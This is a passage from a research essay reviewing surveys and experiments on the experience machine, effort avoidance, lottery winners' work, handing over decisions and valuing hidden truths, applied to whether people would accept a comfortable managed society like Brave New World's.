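Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. In August 2012 he handed out seven different scenarios in four lecture classes, one to each student. Four of them form a sequence. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the size of each step, and adding the steps to the first figure gives approximate values for the two in the middle:

| Version | What is new in it | Chose the machine |
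|---|---|---|
| Nozick's | | 16% |
| Self | Fewer irrelevant factors | about 32% |
| Stranger | The reader decides what is best for a stranger | about 44% |
| Stranger, no status quo | The stranger has already spent half his life in a machine | 55% |

In the last version, the stranger, Boris, has just found out that he has been switching between reality and a machine, and he must now choose one of them for good. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. Whatever he chooses, he will live just as long, forget having chosen and believe that he is in reality. Weijers told readers to assume that the machines always work, to ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, and to say what would be best for Boris himself.

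The overall rise is too large to be due to chance. Each of the three steps is also statistically significant, with p-values of 0.004, 0.035 and 0.025 (the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that big if the change of wording had no effect). The 55% figure represents 42 of 77 students and has a margin of error of about 11 points, so Weijers's result shows that the overwhelming majority for reality disappears, but not whether a majority of such students would favour the machine.

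It is less clear that each step removes only bias. The first probably does, mostly, because doubts about whether the machine works are irrelevant to Nozick's question. The case for the second is that people think more clearly about a stranger than about themselves, but they also know less about the stranger. A woman who would give up much pleasure to finish a real novel has no reason to think Boris wants to write one, and she may recommend pleasure simply because nearly everyone likes it.

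The third step has a different problem. As Weijers intended, Boris has no single status quo, but his history shows that he does badly in reality. Some readers may have sent him back to the machine for that reason. If so, they might advise someone with a happier past to choose real life, and the last 12 points would partly measure sympathy for Boris.

An earlier run of the experiment, in 2011, produced slightly higher figures for the last two versions, 48% and just over 60%. The only difference between the texts was that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions and faced tough situations in the 2011 text, but only felt as though they did in the 2012 one. A loss of real autonomy would matter a great deal to anyone thinking about a managed society, but the difference in results, four to six points, is small enough to be chance.

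### When friends and family have gone in

In 2018 Weijers tested Smith's point about relationships. He paid Americans on Mechanical Turk to consider a permanent place in an experience machine, where life would be much more enjoyable and varied than real life, and free of illness and disability. Each machine served one person, so users would never meet anyone real, but they would experience the company of enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said the best thing for them would be to accept the place.

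Another 101 people read the same text with the added information that all their family, friends and dependants had already accepted places in their own machines, and that the respondent would never have contact with them again, in reality or in a machine. Of this group, 68% said they should accept, 26 points more than without this addition. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

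The machine offers the same thing in both versions, and only reality has become worse. Many people who choose reality in the usual version appear to be choosing to stay with particular people. Weijers infers from the fall in the share choosing reality, from 58% to 32%, that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. That doesn't follow, because the percentages measure how many people chose reality, not how much they valued it. If many were nearly undecided, a small change in how much each of them valued reality could have changed their choices.

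The remaining 32% are not all devoted to truth either. Some may want to make new friends who are real, be attached to a place, or distrust the machine. In his 2019 slides, Weijers tries to separate these motives with further thought experiments. In one, every other human has vanished, and the last person alive can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates everyone she has lost, with equal pleasure either way. He expects most people to choose the simulated company, but he had not yet tested this in a survey.

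He also looked for traits that predict who would enter. Respondents were more likely to accept if they had felt depressed during the past week or were more interested in virtual reality. Weijers calls this part of the analysis fishing because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so these results need to be replicated. The depression result is at least what one would expect if people compare the machine with their own lives, although Nozick wanted them to imagine an average life.

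### Changing the feelings and keeping the world

To test whether the machine itself was putting people off, Hindriks and Douven replaced it with less invasive options. While 29% of their participants would use the machine, 53% would take an "experience pill" that provided the pleasant experiences without a tank or electrodes, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning.

Part of the increase may be because pills are more familiar than tanks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a more important difference. Someone on the experience pill still lives in the real world, with real people, but the pill changes how she feels about it. The choice is therefore between pleasure and feelings that fit the situation, such as sadness at a funeral, so a person can accept the pill and still care very much about reality.

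This makes the pill a poor test of Nozick's claim but a better model of the World State in *Brave New World*, whose citizens take soma and go on living among real people. A slight majority accepted the pill, which suggests that a mood drug wouldn't by itself make most people refuse a comfortable future. A much larger share accepted the functioning pill, which suggests that people would rather become more capable than more contented, although accepting one pill doesn't mean preferring it to the other.

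### Equal pleasure

Weijers's scenarios all make the machine much more enjoyable than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that these scenarios can't show whether people think reality is good for them, because someone may value reality but value a large gain in pleasure more. De Brigard's results fit this view. Half of his students preferred the machine to a pleasant life in Monaco, but 87% preferred it to prison.

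Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality, and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk. This time 73 of them, or 90%, said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed, despite the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't offer the option "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would have wanted. Participants' written explanations make this omission less serious. Only one of the 73 said that the two lives were equally good, and most of the others explained why reality mattered. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two options, but almost nobody deliberately chose the machine.

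A deeper objection is what Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls the freebie problem. Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should advise him to choose it, because there is a 1% chance that reality is worth something. Nearly unanimous support for reality in this case therefore doesn't show how much anyone wants it.

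A little algebra shows how Rowland's result and Weijers's can both be right. Let g be the extra pleasure that the machine offers, and let r be the value that a person places on reality, measured in the same units. She prefers reality when

r > g

Rowland set g at zero, so anyone with an r above zero chooses reality. Weijers made g large. Suppose that out of 100 people, 10 place no value on reality, 45 value it at 3 units and 45 value it at 10. When g is 0, 90 of them choose reality and the other 10 have no reason to prefer either option. When g is 5, only the 45 who value reality most choose it. This hypothetical group matches both sets of results, even though everyone's values stay the same.

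Neither survey measures r. A researcher could estimate it by giving different groups different values of g, from nothing up to bliss, and recording where support for reality drops. That would be more informative than another survey with a single value of g, although respondents would need a way to picture what "twice as enjoyable" means.

### The reversal tests

So far the evidence of status quo bias comes from changing where the imagined person starts. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more general method in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which applies to any quantity that could go up or down. They were writing about proposals to enhance human intelligence, but the procedure works for other things. It has four steps:

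1. Find someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. Ask her about changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks this would also make things worse, ask her to explain why the present level can't be improved by moving it either way.
4. If she has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Weijers calls the comparison between Nozick's machine and the Trip to Reality a reversal test. It is closely related to Bostrom and Ord's test, but it switches which option is the status quo, while in their test people consider a change in the opposite direction.

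A man might say that a society which removed most of the worry from ordinary life would be shallow, but that giving people more worry than they have now would be cruel. He is claiming that the present amount is about right. That would be quite a coincidence, because nobody chose this amount. It results from medicine, wages, policing and luck, and it was different a century ago. He might answer that people need some worry to stay alert, as Tibor Scitovsky's idea of an optimum level of arousal would suggest. This explains why the best amount isn't zero, but not why it is today's amount. A better answer would be that large changes are risky or hard to undo, and Bostrom and Ord accept reasons of this kind. Such reasons support going slowly, but they would not justify a permanent refusal.

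The Savage in *Brave New World* easily passes the test for status quo bias, because he says yes when Mustapha Mond offers him more hunger, lice and fear of tomorrow. His position may still be wrong for other reasons.

Someone who objects to the World State because it takes away freedom also passes the reversal test. She would probably say that people should have more freedom than they have now, so she isn't treating the present amount as ideal. The test is a much bigger problem for some objections to a comfortable managed future than for others. It works best on one feature at a time, because applying it to the whole package would hide these differences.

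The double reversal test is for people who have given an explanation at step 3 that is hard to assess:

1. Start with someone who thinks that raising the quantity and lowering it would both be bad.
2. Ask her to imagine that some natural event is about to push it one way, and ask whether people should intervene to keep it at its present level.
3. If she says yes, ask her to imagine that the event later comes to an end. With the intervention still in place, the quantity will now move past its original level. Should people undo the intervention?
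4. If she says no, she has a reason to favour making the same intervention today, without any natural event.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a chemical in the water supply that will lower everyone's intelligence unless people have a therapy that raises it by the same amount. When the chemical disappears, people can either become cleverer than before or reverse the therapy to stay as they were. Most readers would presumably find it odd to reverse it.

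For a comfortable future, the event could be a virus that makes everyone more anxious. A safe drug returns them to the level of worry that people have now. Forty years later the virus dies out, and anyone still taking the drug will be calmer than people have ever been. If it would be wrong to make them give it up, it is hard to see why offering the drug now would be a disaster. Someone who thinks they should stop taking it must value ordinary worry for some reason other than a preference for leaving things as they are, since that preference would favor keeping the drug.

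A variant of this case replaces the drug with a council of managers who take over most decisions during the emergency. Many people who would let the population keep the drug would want the council to step down once the virus had gone. This is another sign that the questions of comfort and management should be answered separately.

The World State illustrates a weakness in the second half of the test. It began as a response to a war, and centuries later hardly anyone wants to undo it. A reader who imagines herself at the later date may take on the attachment she would have formed to it by then. Her reluctance to reverse the intervention could be a judgement that life has improved, or it could be bias towards the new status quo, as it may have been for De Brigard's students. To guard against this bias, she should be able to say what would be lost by going back.

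### From a private machine to a managed society

After these corrections, people still prefer reality, but much less strongly than the original 84% suggests. Nearly everybody chooses reality when they give up nothing by doing so. If the machine offers far more pleasure, between about a third and two thirds choose reality in the more careful surveys, depending on the details. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) use such results to reject the claim that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine, and they seem to be right. But a large minority refuse an extremely pleasant life under almost every wording, and the surveys that reduce this share the most do so partly by removing things that people reasonably care about, such as their friends.

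So no single corrected percentage can replace the 84%. Removing the fear of a breakdown corrects a misunderstanding, which improves the evidence about Nozick's question. Removing a respondent's family from the scenario changes the options she is choosing between, which helps show what people's answers depend on.

Even a perfect survey about the machine would leave open much of the question about a comfortable managed future, because someone who rejects the machine for being fake has given no reason to reject a real society. Users of the machine are wrong about nearly everything, including whether the people they love are there, while citizens of the World State are wrong about history and religion but have real work, food and colleagues.

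Conversely, a person could choose to enter Nozick's machine but refuse to live in the World State of *Brave New World*. The machine can give her the experience of danger, poetry and years of struggle, most of which the World State has abolished. She might want to feel that she had written a tragedy, and nobody in the World State wants to write one. Kelly Inglis's machine, which gives only a constant high, is closer to the World State in this one respect.

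Trust is another difference. Weijers told his respondents that the machines always work, and Nozick stipulates that his aliens are trustworthy, so a worry about malfunction counts as imaginative resistance. In a survey about a real proposal for a managed society, the equivalent worry is whether the managers would stay competent and kind. That would be one of the best reasons for refusing, so a researcher who discounted it as a failure of imagination would lose good evidence.

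People also enter an experience machine one at a time and by choice, while a managed society includes nearly everyone, even children who never agreed to it. This gives people moral reasons to object, which Weijers told his respondents to ignore. But it may also make people more willing to join. In his 2018 survey, acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when respondents' friends and family had already entered, even though respondents would never see them again. In a managed society, by contrast, people would have to join to keep seeing friends and family who already had.

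## Observing choices: effort, work, control and illusion

People can't choose to live in the World State of *Brave New World*, but they face smaller choices that resemble parts of it. They can take the easier of two tasks, stop working after a windfall, let someone else decide for them, or settle for a pleasant falsehood. Economists and psychologists have studied all four, mostly in settings where the choice had real consequences for somebody. Unlike people who say in a survey that they value control, participants who pay to keep it give up money, though often only a tiny amount.

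### Avoiding effort

In 2010, Wouter Kool and colleagues published the demand selection task, the usual test of whether people avoid mental effort. A participant repeatedly picks one of two cues, and each pick brings up a digit that she must judge as either odd or even, or as large or small. One cue switches between these two questions often and the other seldom does. Frequent switching is harder, so someone who dislikes mental effort should come to favour the cue that seldom switches. Experimenters don't tell participants that the cues differ or reward them for choosing either one, according to *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* Several participants notice the difference anyway, and some evidence suggests that they then avoid the harder cue even more.

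In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did this task and chose the easier cue 65% of the time. The rate was higher in other versions. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 50 participants could either follow a colour cue or make a harder judgement about quantities. They followed the colour cue on 87% of trials, and 46 of them used it on more than half of their trials.

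Random choice would produce 50%, so 65% is a definite but not strong preference. Some people don't have this preference. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports two experiments in which the levels of difficulty on offer were fairly close together. As a group, participants were roughly indifferent between them, and some individuals preferred the harder level.

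People might also be avoiding mistakes, not effort. The 811 participants were right 95% of the time with the easier cue and 93% with the harder one, a small difference but a reliable one. Lack of ability is a less likely explanation, because participants with higher IQs chose the easier cue slightly more often. (They may simply have been quicker to notice that it was easier.)

The main limitation is that the harder cue offers no benefit, such as learning, more money or something to be proud of. Participants give up nothing by choosing ease, just as Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality in Rowland's version of the experience machine. Their choices show that most people prefer to avoid effort, but not how strongly, or whether anyone would sacrifice something worthwhile to avoid it. Someone who would reject a comfortable future for poetry and danger, like the Savage in *Brave New World*,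 could still pick the easier cue on every trial.

Choices also don't show how the effort felt. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) pooled people's own ratings from 170 studies in 29 countries, in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks, from laboratory puzzles to equipment tests. All the ratings came from the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Higher ratings of mental effort were strongly associated with more unpleasant feelings. David and colleagues tested whether this association varied with fifteen features of the tasks and participants, such as whether people had been to university and whether the task gave feedback. Only the region where a study was done made a significant difference, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America. They conclude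 that mental effort is inherently aversive.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The index measures how irritated, stressed and discouraged people felt, but not their enjoyment or satisfaction. A climber might report high effort and stress while greatly enjoying the climb. People also tend to fail more often at difficult tasks, so some of the bad feeling may come from failure. Still, the pattern is so uniform that it is hard to argue that most people like mental effort in itself.

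David and colleagues ask why millions of people play chess if mental effort is aversive. They answer that choosing an effortful activity doesn't imply enjoying the effort. Employees and students often choose demanding work, but they may like only what it gets them, even though an onlooker might assume they have come to like the strain.

### Avoiding idleness

Freedom from effort can be unpleasant too. In 2010 Christopher Hsee and colleagues gave students about a quarter of an hour to fill between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one nearby and sit waiting, or use up the time by walking to a distant place to hand it in. They got a chocolate at either place. When the chocolates were the same, only about a third of the students walked. When they were different, nearly three fifths did, although the researchers varied which kind was where, so the far one was no better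 on average. The walkers felt happier afterwards than those who had waited. So did students whom the researchers had made to keep busy, so the difference wasn't just because cheerful people chose to walk.

Hsee and colleagues concluded that people dread idleness but need a reason to be busy, and that even a flimsy reason is enough. This is compatible with the finding that people avoid the harder cue in the demand selection task, because the task gives them no reason to choose it.

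Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported a more extreme case in 2014. They left people alone in a bare room, without phones or anything to read, and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts for between six and fifteen minutes. Many found this hard and didn't much enjoy it. In one study, the room also contained a button that gave an electric shock. The 42 participants whose results the researchers counted had all tried the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid another. During the fifteen minutes, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women gave themselves at least one shock.

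Most of the participants, 24 of the 42, never pressed the button, though people often retell this famous result as if everybody preferred pain to thinking. Some of the others may have been curious whether the shock was as bad as they remembered, and one or two presses in 15 minutes are little evidence of how someone would want to live. David and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vogel and colleagues with the opposite result, in which people sometimes chose physical pain to avoid mental effort. So people will occasionally hurt themselves to avoid either thinking hard or having nothing to think about, roughly as Scitovsky's optimum level of arousal would predict.

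Michael Inzlicht and colleagues called this tension the effort paradox in a 2018 review. People avoid effort, yet they also value it, and sometimes value a thing more because it was hard to get. David and colleagues describe three lines of research on how effort comes to be valued. People differ in how much they seek out and enjoy hard thinking, a trait called "need for cognition", which psychologists measure with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve". Effort can also become rewarding through training. In one experiment, rats that had to run up and down an alley five times for their food later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had run it once. Each group had only five rats, but many other experiments point the same way. Finally, many cultures and religions treat hard work as a sign of good character.

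The rat experiments make it harder to infer what people want by nature. If rewards can teach an animal to tolerate effort, and perhaps to like it, then a person's appetite for effort depends partly on her upbringing. A woman who prefers hard books may have had parents who praised her for finishing them. Her taste for difficulty could then be as much an adaptive preference as a Delta's dislike of books, even though it came from praise rather than electric shocks.

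None of this counts heavily against the World State in *Brave New World*, because its citizens aren't idle. They work a full day and then play Obstacle Golf. Hsee's results might even appeal to Mustapha Mond. If a flimsy reason is enough to get people moving, and moving makes them happier, then a manager can keep a population content by inventing reasons. Hsee and colleagues suggested something similar, that a government could make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges. Someone who finds that idea repellent wants the bridge to be needed, so her objection isn't to idleness.

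### Working after a windfall

Researchers have long asked people whether they would work if they didn't have to. In 1955 Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80% of employed American men said they would keep working if they inherited enough money to live comfortably. The General Social Survey has asked Americans a similar question since the 1970s, and around seven in ten usually say they would continue.

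Lotteries give researchers one of the few chances to compare what people say about a comfortable life with what they do when they get one. Comparing winners with the general public would be misleading, because people who play lotteries differ from those who don't. In a 2017 study of Swedish lotteries, David Cesarini and colleagues instead compared people who had the same chance of winning in the same draw, so that only luck determined who got a large prize. For every 100 kronor won, winners earned about 1.1 kronor less per year before tax. Their earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for years, and the drop was similar across sex, age and education level.

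Mikhail Golosov and colleagues used tax records to compare Americans who had just won a lottery with those who would win in a later year, and who therefore had similar habits and luck. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, a household earned about 50 cents less, paid about 10 cents less in tax on its earnings, and spent about 60 cents more. Richer households cut their earnings by more than poorer ones.

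The Swedish and American figures are closer than they look. If a Swedish winner spreads her prize evenly over 25 years, ignoring interest, each 100 kronor gives her 4 kronor a year. She earns 1.1 kronor a year less, so she uses a little over a quarter of the prize to work less. The American households used about half. The comparison is rough, partly because the American figure includes spouses' earnings, but in both countries people used part of the money to work less and the rest to live better.

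The survey answers are broadly honest. The prizes lowered winners' earnings only slightly, so most winners can't have resigned, and smaller studies that followed up winners of very large prizes also found most of them still working. But the survey question allows only two answers, continue or stop, and the lottery data suggest that many people would rather work less. A woman who says she would keep working may mean it, then win and go down to three days a week. Her answer was honest, but her choice shows that she prefers two more days off to the wages for them.

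Love of work doesn't explain all the work that lottery winners continue to do. Most prizes aren't large enough to live on for life, and people with more money can still want to buy more. Some winners kept working because they needed the wages, which makes them look more attached to their jobs than they are. The survey question avoids this problem by specifying enough money for life.

Other people's behaviour matters as well. A lottery winner who quits her job is free while everyone she knows is at work, and she may have to explain her choice. In a society where nobody needed a job, she would have company and nothing to explain, which might make giving up work much more attractive. Such a society might also remove some of her current reasons for working, such as doing something that other people depend on. Lottery winners' choices can't show which effect would be larger, because winning changes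 their own finances but not the rest of society.

### Handing over control

Mond and the other Controllers decide nearly everything for the citizens of the World State. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) tested how readily people let someone else make a much smaller decision, about investing two dollars.

The participants, Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, faced 18 investment problems, two of them attention checks. A typical problem offered a certain $2 or one of four coin-toss gambles, ranging from $3 or $1.50 to $6 or nothing. Everyone did every problem twice. In one round they had to choose for themselves and pay a 25-cent fee. In the other they could pay the same fee to have their own choice or accept the choice of "Pat" for free. Pat was another worker, picked for having made the most common choices in an earlier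 version of the study. Participants knew this about Pat but didn't see Pat's choices, and they didn't learn how any investment had turned out until the end. One decision, drawn at random, then counted for real money.

The researchers varied the order of the rounds and what a participant had to do if she kept control:

| Situation when Pat's help was available | What keeping control involved | Gave up control |
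|---|---|---|
| Had already chosen in this problem | Her earlier choice stood | 31% |
| Had already chosen in this problem | She had to choose again | 46% |
| Had never seen the problem | She had to choose for the first time | 55% |

The percentages are shares of decisions, averaged over the 674 participants who passed both attention checks. Pat was equally competent in all three groups, and the fee was the same. The groups differed in how much thinking a participant could avoid by handing over the decision. In an earlier version of the paper, *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) attributed about two thirds of the 24-point gap to avoiding a decision and one third to having no experience of the problem. This split comes from the middle row of the table, which is 15 points from the top row and 9 from the bottom.

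The size of the middle figure is surprising, because these people had already worked out an answer and could have selected it again in seconds. Half of them had that answer on the screen, but the reminder made no significant difference, so the researchers combined the two halves. The participants don't seem to have been in a hurry to leave, either. Their average session was about as long as in the group whose earlier choices stood, and leaving out the fastest tenth of participants didn't change the result.

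Several follow-up experiments make it unlikely that people were just clicking without thinking:

- When Pat was someone who had made the least common choices, newcomers to the problems gave up control 17 points less often.
- When a random draw replaced Pat, 21% gave up control if their earlier choice stood and 36% if they had to choose.
- When participants could see exactly what Pat had chosen, the figures were 60% and 68%.

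In 49% of cases, Pat had chosen the same option as the participant, who then had little reason to pay 25 cents to get the same thing by choosing for themselves. These cases could account for most of the 60%, but people must still have accepted a choice that differed from their own in at least 11% of cases.

Another follow-up separated thinking from control. All the participants were new to the problems. Half of them had to name an option every time, even when they let Pat decide, so giving up control didn't spare them any thought. They still gave it up 43% of the time, compared with 52% for participants who could avoid thinking by letting Pat decide. The desire to avoid thinking therefore explains only part of the willingness to give up control. The rest presumably comes from trusting Pat, from not caring, or from the fee for keeping control, which was 25 cents of the $2.25 that participants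 had for each problem. Because of the fee, anyone who kept control must have wanted it, but someone with no preference would let Pat decide to save the money.

Some people may also dislike the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* lists guilt, pride, enjoyment of autonomy and anxiety about responsibility among the reasons choosing can matter to people apart from what they get. A participant who hands a gamble to Pat can't blame herself if it loses. Avoiding that blame would be a real benefit to her, but an observer could learn little from her choice about whether she thinks Pat knows best.

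People who had already made up their minds paid to keep their own choice 69% of the time, even with two dollars at stake and a sensible alternative on offer, which shows a fair amount of attachment to running one's own affairs. But people in a managed society would mostly be in the position of the newcomers. Someone who has never chosen a career has no earlier decision to defend, and choosing one would take much more thought than an investment problem. If the pattern carries over, people who grew up with managers would hand over more decisions than people asked to accept managers for the first time, even if both groups had the same character and values.

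The result probably does not carry over to Mond's citizens in *Brave New World*. Pat was an ordinary worker who had no stake in the outcome and no power beyond one small bet, and participants could accept Pat's choice in one problem and refuse it in the next. The experiment measures delegation, as when someone lets a friend order dinner. Mond's citizens never had the option of keeping the decision, so they have not delegated it.

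People's guesses about who would want a Pat were mostly wrong. Dykstra and colleagues paid a separate group to predict accurately how often different kinds of people would give up control. The group expected women to do so 11 or 12 points more often than men, and expected higher rates among people without degrees than among graduates, and among Democrats than among Republicans. None of these differences reliably appeared. Only age mattered, with people under 33 giving up control somewhat more often, as the group had predicted. These results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that some other section of the public would be glad to have managers.

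### Paying for a fact nobody will learn

Citizens of the World State hold false beliefs about history and religion, and most of them will never find out. Researchers can't use revealed preference to measure whether people would mind this, because people know what they are choosing. If a woman is offered a real thing or a convincing fake and picks the real one, her choice shows that she prefers having the real thing and knowing it is real. Researchers can't tell from this whether she would still prefer it without knowing.

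*Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) gets around this by having people choose for somebody else. Its preregistered design describes a participant called Alex, who is to receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth. The books contain either handwritten notes from Milgrom and Roth to Alex or fake notes. Alex strictly prefers the real ones. Once he has the books, neither he nor anyone else can tell the difference, so the real ones wouldn't fetch a higher price. Alex also gets an unexpected bonus.

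Other participants then decide how much of that bonus to give up on Alex's behalf so that he gets the real notes. They answer a series of questions in which the fake notes come with increasing amounts of money, from $0 to $50. Someone who picks the real notes over the fake notes plus $5, but picks the fake notes once they come with $7, values the real ones at between $5 and $7 for Alex. Each participant does this for two situations, one in which Alex will learn which notes he has and one in which he never will. The second measures how much participants value Alex having the real notes, apart from his knowing that he has them.

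In *Forecasting experimental participants' value for satisfying preferences when beliefs are fixed*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) ask other people to predict the experiment's results. They describe the experiment as incentivised, which in economics means that participants' payments depend on their choices.

In the abstract of *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42% of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what he believes, 22% treated it as depending only on what he believes, and 29% cared about both belief and reality. The remaining 7% fit none of these descriptions. In the case of Alex's books, someone in the 42% would sacrifice the same amount of Alex's bonus for real notes whether or not Alex would find out, while someone in the 22% would sacrifice nothing unless he would.

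About seven in ten participants thought a fact could matter to a person who will never learn it. The experiment's series of questions also measured how much they valued the fact, which makes it better evidence in that respect than Rowland's survey about the experience machine.

But the participants were spending a stranger's money. They could take $5 from Alex's surprise bonus to buy him something they considered more worthy, and lose nothing themselves. Arrieta and Bolte assume, perhaps wrongly, that people choose for others as they would for themselves. Weijers's students recommended the experience machine more often to a stranger than to themselves, so people choosing for Alex might care less about reality than they would in their own case. Or they might care more, because handing someone a forged note feels like deceiving him, and a participant who thinks lying is wrong has a reason to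 avoid it that is unrelated to Alex's well-being.

Alex's wish for authentic handwriting from two economists was also strange, and the participants knew about it. They may have been respecting his wish without sharing it. If Alex had preferred the fakes, or hadn't cared, the same people might have bought him the fakes. A citizen of the World State who has learned not to care about history has no unmet wish for the truth that others could respect.

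### From small choices to a permanent one

Across all four kinds of choice, people took comfort most readily when they had little to lose by it. They skipped effort that achieved nothing, and let Pat decide when they hadn't made a decision of their own. When they had something to lose, most kept at least part of it: winners kept earning, participants who had made up their minds paid to have their own way, and about seven in ten people were willing to count a hidden truth as part of Alex's welfare. This behaviour doesn't fit well with Mond's view that people want comfort above everything else, or with the view that they prefer hardship, since hardly anybody chose difficulty for its own sake.

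It is hard to predict from these separate choices whether people would accept a whole society built around comfort, partly because a person can want more of something without wanting as much as possible. Suppose a busy nurse values h hours of ease a day at 12h − h² units. Four hours are worth 32 to her and five are worth 35, so she will gladly take a fifth. Sixteen hours are worth −64, so she would refuse them even if the alternative were no ease at all. An observer who saw only her small choices would record a consistent preference for ease. Lottery winners who cut their hours but don't resign may likewise want more ease only up to a point.

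Being able to go back matters even more. Imagine that a man isn't sure whether a comfortable managed life would suit him. He thinks there is a 60% chance that it would, in which case each year is worth 10 units more to him than a year of his present life, and a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case each year is worth 20 units less. On average a year is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If the choice is permanent and he has 30 years left, he expects to lose 60 units, so he refuses. If he can leave after a year, he risks only that first year, and he stays for the other 29 only if he likes it:

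−2 + 0.6 × 29 × 10 = 172

He should accept the trial. His tastes and beliefs are the same in both cases, but an observer who saw him accept would be wrong to conclude that he would sign up for life. Nearly every choice in these studies is temporary, like the trial. A participant who lets Pat decide one problem can refuse on the next, and someone who wastes an evening on social media can read a book tomorrow. Lottery prizes come closest to a lasting change, but even a winner who resigns can usually look for another job.

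The arithmetic holds only if a year of comfort leaves the man's judgement unchanged. If the year changes his tastes, he may decide to stay even though he would have considered it a failure by the standards he had when he signed up. He may also find it hard to go back to his old job, because his skills have faded or his employer has replaced him. He would then have moved permanently without ever deciding to, and his staying would be poor evidence that he would have agreed to a permanent move at the start.

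## Explaining why what people say differs from what they choose

A woman says at lunch that she would choose the difficult book, but at nine o'clock she is watching the series. There are several possible explanations besides hypocrisy. When she pictured the evening at lunch, she may have forgotten how tired she would be. She may have named the book because she thinks reading is more worthwhile, and chosen the series because she finds watching more pleasant. She may have meant to read and given in to temptation. Or her colleagues may all watch the series, and she didn't want to be the only one with nothing to say about it on Friday.

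If she forgot about being tired, her choice is better evidence of what she wants than her words, but if she gave in to temptation, her words are better evidence. If she watched because everybody else does, neither shows what she would want if she and her colleagues could decide together. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but researchers can test them separately because the gap should shrink under different conditions for each.

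### Near and distant choices

Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal*, proposed that the further off in time an event is, the more people picture it by a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence, and the less by its concrete details. Someone who signs up in January for a charity race in September thinks about her health and the charity, but on the morning of the race she thinks about the rain. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, extended the idea to events that are distant because they happen in another place, happen to somebody else, or are hypothetical.

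Values are abstract too, so they should affect distant plans more. *When values matter* (Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, 2009) found in two experiments that people's values predicted their intentions for the distant future better than their intentions for the near future. In a third experiment, values predicted intentions for more distant situations, while considerations of feasibility predicted intentions for nearer ones. All three experiments measured intentions, so they don't show what people end up doing.

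A question about living in the World State of *Brave New World* is distant in nearly every way, since the society is hypothetical, far in the future and full of other people. If the theory is right, people will answer it by thinking about values such as freedom and truth, and hardly about convenience. When they are offered comfort this evening, they will think about convenience first. The theory may also help explain why Karnofsky's respondents rated abstractions such as "no one goes hungry" so much higher than any whole society.

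The economist Robin Hanson thinks that distant judgements are the mistaken ones. In *Beware Far Values* he starts from the claim that people balance values and practicality about right in near choices, but give values much more weight in distant ones. He can't see why values would matter more in distant choices, so he concludes that people are greatly biased towards values when they think about distant things. He adds that judging a policy or a future properly takes a lot of detail, but most people form their opinions quickly.

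Hanson's starting point is doubtful, because people often regret near choices and pay to prevent them. People also have good reason to give values more weight when choosing a society. A loss of freedom that would hardly matter for one evening could matter a great deal over a lifetime, while tiredness on a particular Thursday wouldn't matter at all. But Hanson's point about detail is a good one. Someone who rejects the World State without thinking about who would grow the food and nurse the sick has left out things she would care about if she lived there.

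In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, Hanson quotes a summary of research in which people's values didn't predict what they did or planned to do. One example is John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 study of seminary students who passed someone in need on their way to give a talk. The students' values didn't predict whether they helped, but those who were hurrying because they were late helped much less often. Hanson asks in what sense, if any, people who behave like this are mistaken about what they want. A student who walked past might sincerely want to be helpful, and might have paid too little attention to notice the opportunity.

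### Demanding films and light ones

A well-known experiment about films shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose from a list that included light films, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and demanding ones, such as *Schindler's List*. They define a vice as something that brings a small reward now but a large harm later, and a virtue as the reverse. By this definition, a light film is a mild vice, though it is hard to see what large harm it does later.

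In the figures economists usually quote from the study, 66% of people picked a light film for the same evening, 37% for the next viewing, and 29% for the one after that. People seem to want to have seen serious films like *Schindler's List* but to put off watching them.

Distance would explain why people choose demanding films for later but lighter ones for tonight, since they may think about a film's artistic importance when it is a week away and about how unpleasant three hours of it would be when it is tonight. Temptation would explain it too. Another possibility is that people like variety. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) showed that people who choose several things at once for later pick a more varied set than people who choose each one just before consuming it. Someone who has picked a comedy for tonight may therefore add a serious film for variety. The BehavioralEconomics.com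 entry on *diversification bias* describes the film result as a case where variety-seeking leads people to choose more "virtues", such as serious films.

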